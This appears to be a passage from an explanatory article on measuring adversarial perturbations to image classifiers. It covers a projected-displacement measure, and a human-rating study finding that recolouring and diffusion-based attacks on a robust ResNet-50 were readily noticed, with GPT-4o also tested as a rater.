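Suppose the nearest image of another class is at an L2 distance of 100, so that g is 50. A perturbation with an L2 norm of 60 aimed straight at that image scores 60/50, or 1.2. Random noise with the same norm spreads over about 150,000 values in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, so its component in any one direction is typically only about 0.15. Its score for that image is about 0.15/50, or 0.003.

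The researchers illustrate this with a photograph of rose hips. Heavy noise, motion blur and a change in saturation all leave the fruit recognisable. A fourth change turns it into another class. All four changes have an L∞ norm of 240/255, but their projected displacements differ.

In a broader test, Muthukumar and colleagues applied 150 combinations of corruption and severity to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. They compared each measure's scores for these corruptions with its scores for replacing a photograph with one from another class. No L∞ limit could exclude the replacements without also excluding many harmless corruptions, but projected displacement could separate most of the corruptions from the replacements. DreamSim, a learned distance fitted to human similarity judgements, could too, but it needs a large pretrained network, while projected displacement needs only labelled training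 images.

They also report a theorem that if the measure used the true boundaries between classes, a perfect classifier would never have to give a wrong answer for changes that score up to 1. But knowing those boundaries would already solve the classification task, the same obstacle that Tramèr and colleagues found for aligned distances. The practical version replaces the boundaries with 50 training images per class and the factor of one half, so it loses the guarantee.

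The measure can fail when the object is small. The change that turned Tramèr and colleagues' goldfinch into a pineapple had an L2 norm of 19, but two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. For an image at that distance, g is 65, so even a perturbation pointing straight at it would score only 19/65, or 0.29. The pineapple would reach 1 only if a training image of another class lay within a distance of 38. A limit of 1 would therefore probably allow this replacement, even though it changes the label.

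Replacing whole photographs is an easy test in this respect, because real attacks on a label may change only a small part of the picture. One variant of projected displacement counts only changes inside the outline of the main object, but it still divides by a distance between whole images. Projected displacement also can't show whether a change is noticeable, because it is designed to give heavy noise a low score.

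### Rotated and recoloured photographs

Some changes have large pixel distances and still look natural. For slightly rotated CIFAR-10 photographs, Sharif and colleagues found L∞ distances of at least 0.87, nearly 28 times the usual limit. Rotation moves edges, and moving a sharp black-and-white edge by a single pixel turns some pixels from black to white or the reverse. This gives the maximum L∞ distance of 1, even though the picture looks much the same.

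Recolouring relies on the fact that a wall or a car can plausibly have many colours, so a person who hasn't seen the original may have no reason to suspect a change. Skin and sky have a much narrower range of plausible colours. In *Big but Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations via Semantic Manipulation*, Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019) described one attack that recolours parts of a photograph and another that alters its texture, and they used human ratings to support the title's claim. Fazlija and colleagues object that this study and similar ones lacked the statistical basis to establish that people fail to notice such changes.

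To conclude that altered and untouched pictures look the same, the SCOOTER framework requires positive evidence that their average ratings differ by no more than its margin of 0.2 points. Failing to find a significant difference is not enough, because a small or careless study can easily miss a real one.

This margin comes from the ratings of untouched photographs. Fazlija and colleagues drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants for each of three attacks and compared the groups' average ratings. In the most variable case, these averages ranged from 0.75 to 1.11 around a mean of 0.92. The margin therefore reflects variation between groups of raters, not a level of suspicion at which an inspector would act.

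### Results from 346 raters

Fazlija and colleagues tested three attacks that change colours and three that use diffusion models, a type of image generator. All six had to fool a ResNet-50 network trained to resist L∞ changes of 4/255. The researchers started with 2,966 ImageNet photographs, which they had checked for borders, watermarks and other signs of editing.

Participants first had to pass a test for colour blindness and pick out the altered picture in at least five of six pairs. Each then rated 50 untouched and 50 altered photographs, mixed with six attention checks, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). They saw one picture at a time, without the original for comparison. The 346 people who completed the study gave 34,600 ratings.

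| Attack | What it changes | Photographs that fooled the network | Rating, altered | Rating, untouched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | sharpens edges and deforms backgrounds, using a diffusion model | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | redraws the whole picture, using a diffusion model | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| SemanticAdv | shifts hue and saturation across the picture | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
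| DiffAttack | alters background edges and textures, using a diffusion model | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| cAdv, from Bhattad and colleagues | recolours selected regions | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | recolours regions with colours taken from real scenes | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

Even the smallest gap is more than five times the margin. Failing the test for similar ratings doesn't by itself prove that people can tell the pictures apart, but p-values of 1.000 and a gap above 0.2 are strong evidence that people readily recognised these pictures as altered.

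Untouched photographs got their lowest ratings in the AdvPP and ACA studies, where participants took about 23 minutes on average, compared with 18 or 19 in the others. The less obvious alterations seem to have made people doubt real photographs too, so comparing only the altered pictures would be misleading. SemanticAdv's altered pictures got slightly higher ratings than ACA's, but the gap between altered and untouched pictures was smaller for ACA.

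The raters had an advantage because they knew they were looking for altered pictures, had seen examples of typical edits and had passed a screening test. The choice of network probably mattered more. It already resisted small changes, so the attacks may have needed stronger alterations than against an ordinary network. The researchers had also picked photographs that it classified with high confidence. Fazlija and colleagues note that the colour attacks look subtler in the papers that introduced them. The results show only that these attacks were obvious at the strength needed here, not that recolouring is always obvious.

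A seventh attack stopped as soon as its changes were large enough to fool a separate set of networks. Its gap was the smallest, at 1.01 points, but only 3.6% of its pictures fooled the robust network. Natural Color Fool fooled that network most often and was the easiest to spot.

Automatic scores ranked the methods very differently. One of them, the Fréchet distance, compares the features of a whole set of altered pictures with those of the untouched ones, and lower is better. Natural Color Fool came first with 147 and AdvPP last with 1,865, almost the reverse of people's ratings. The researchers take this as evidence against relying on such measures. Part of the reversal may be an artefact of set size, because the Fréchet distance tends to be higher for small sets, and AdvPP produced about 240 successful pictures, compared with about 2,700 for Natural Color Fool.

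Fazlija and colleagues also gave the pictures to OpenAI's GPT-4o model, with instructions based on those for the human raters. It rated 96% of the untouched photographs as real and flagged about nine in ten pictures from each of four attacks. But it flagged only 29% of AdvPP's pictures and gave them an average rating of +0.50, whereas people gave them −0.52.
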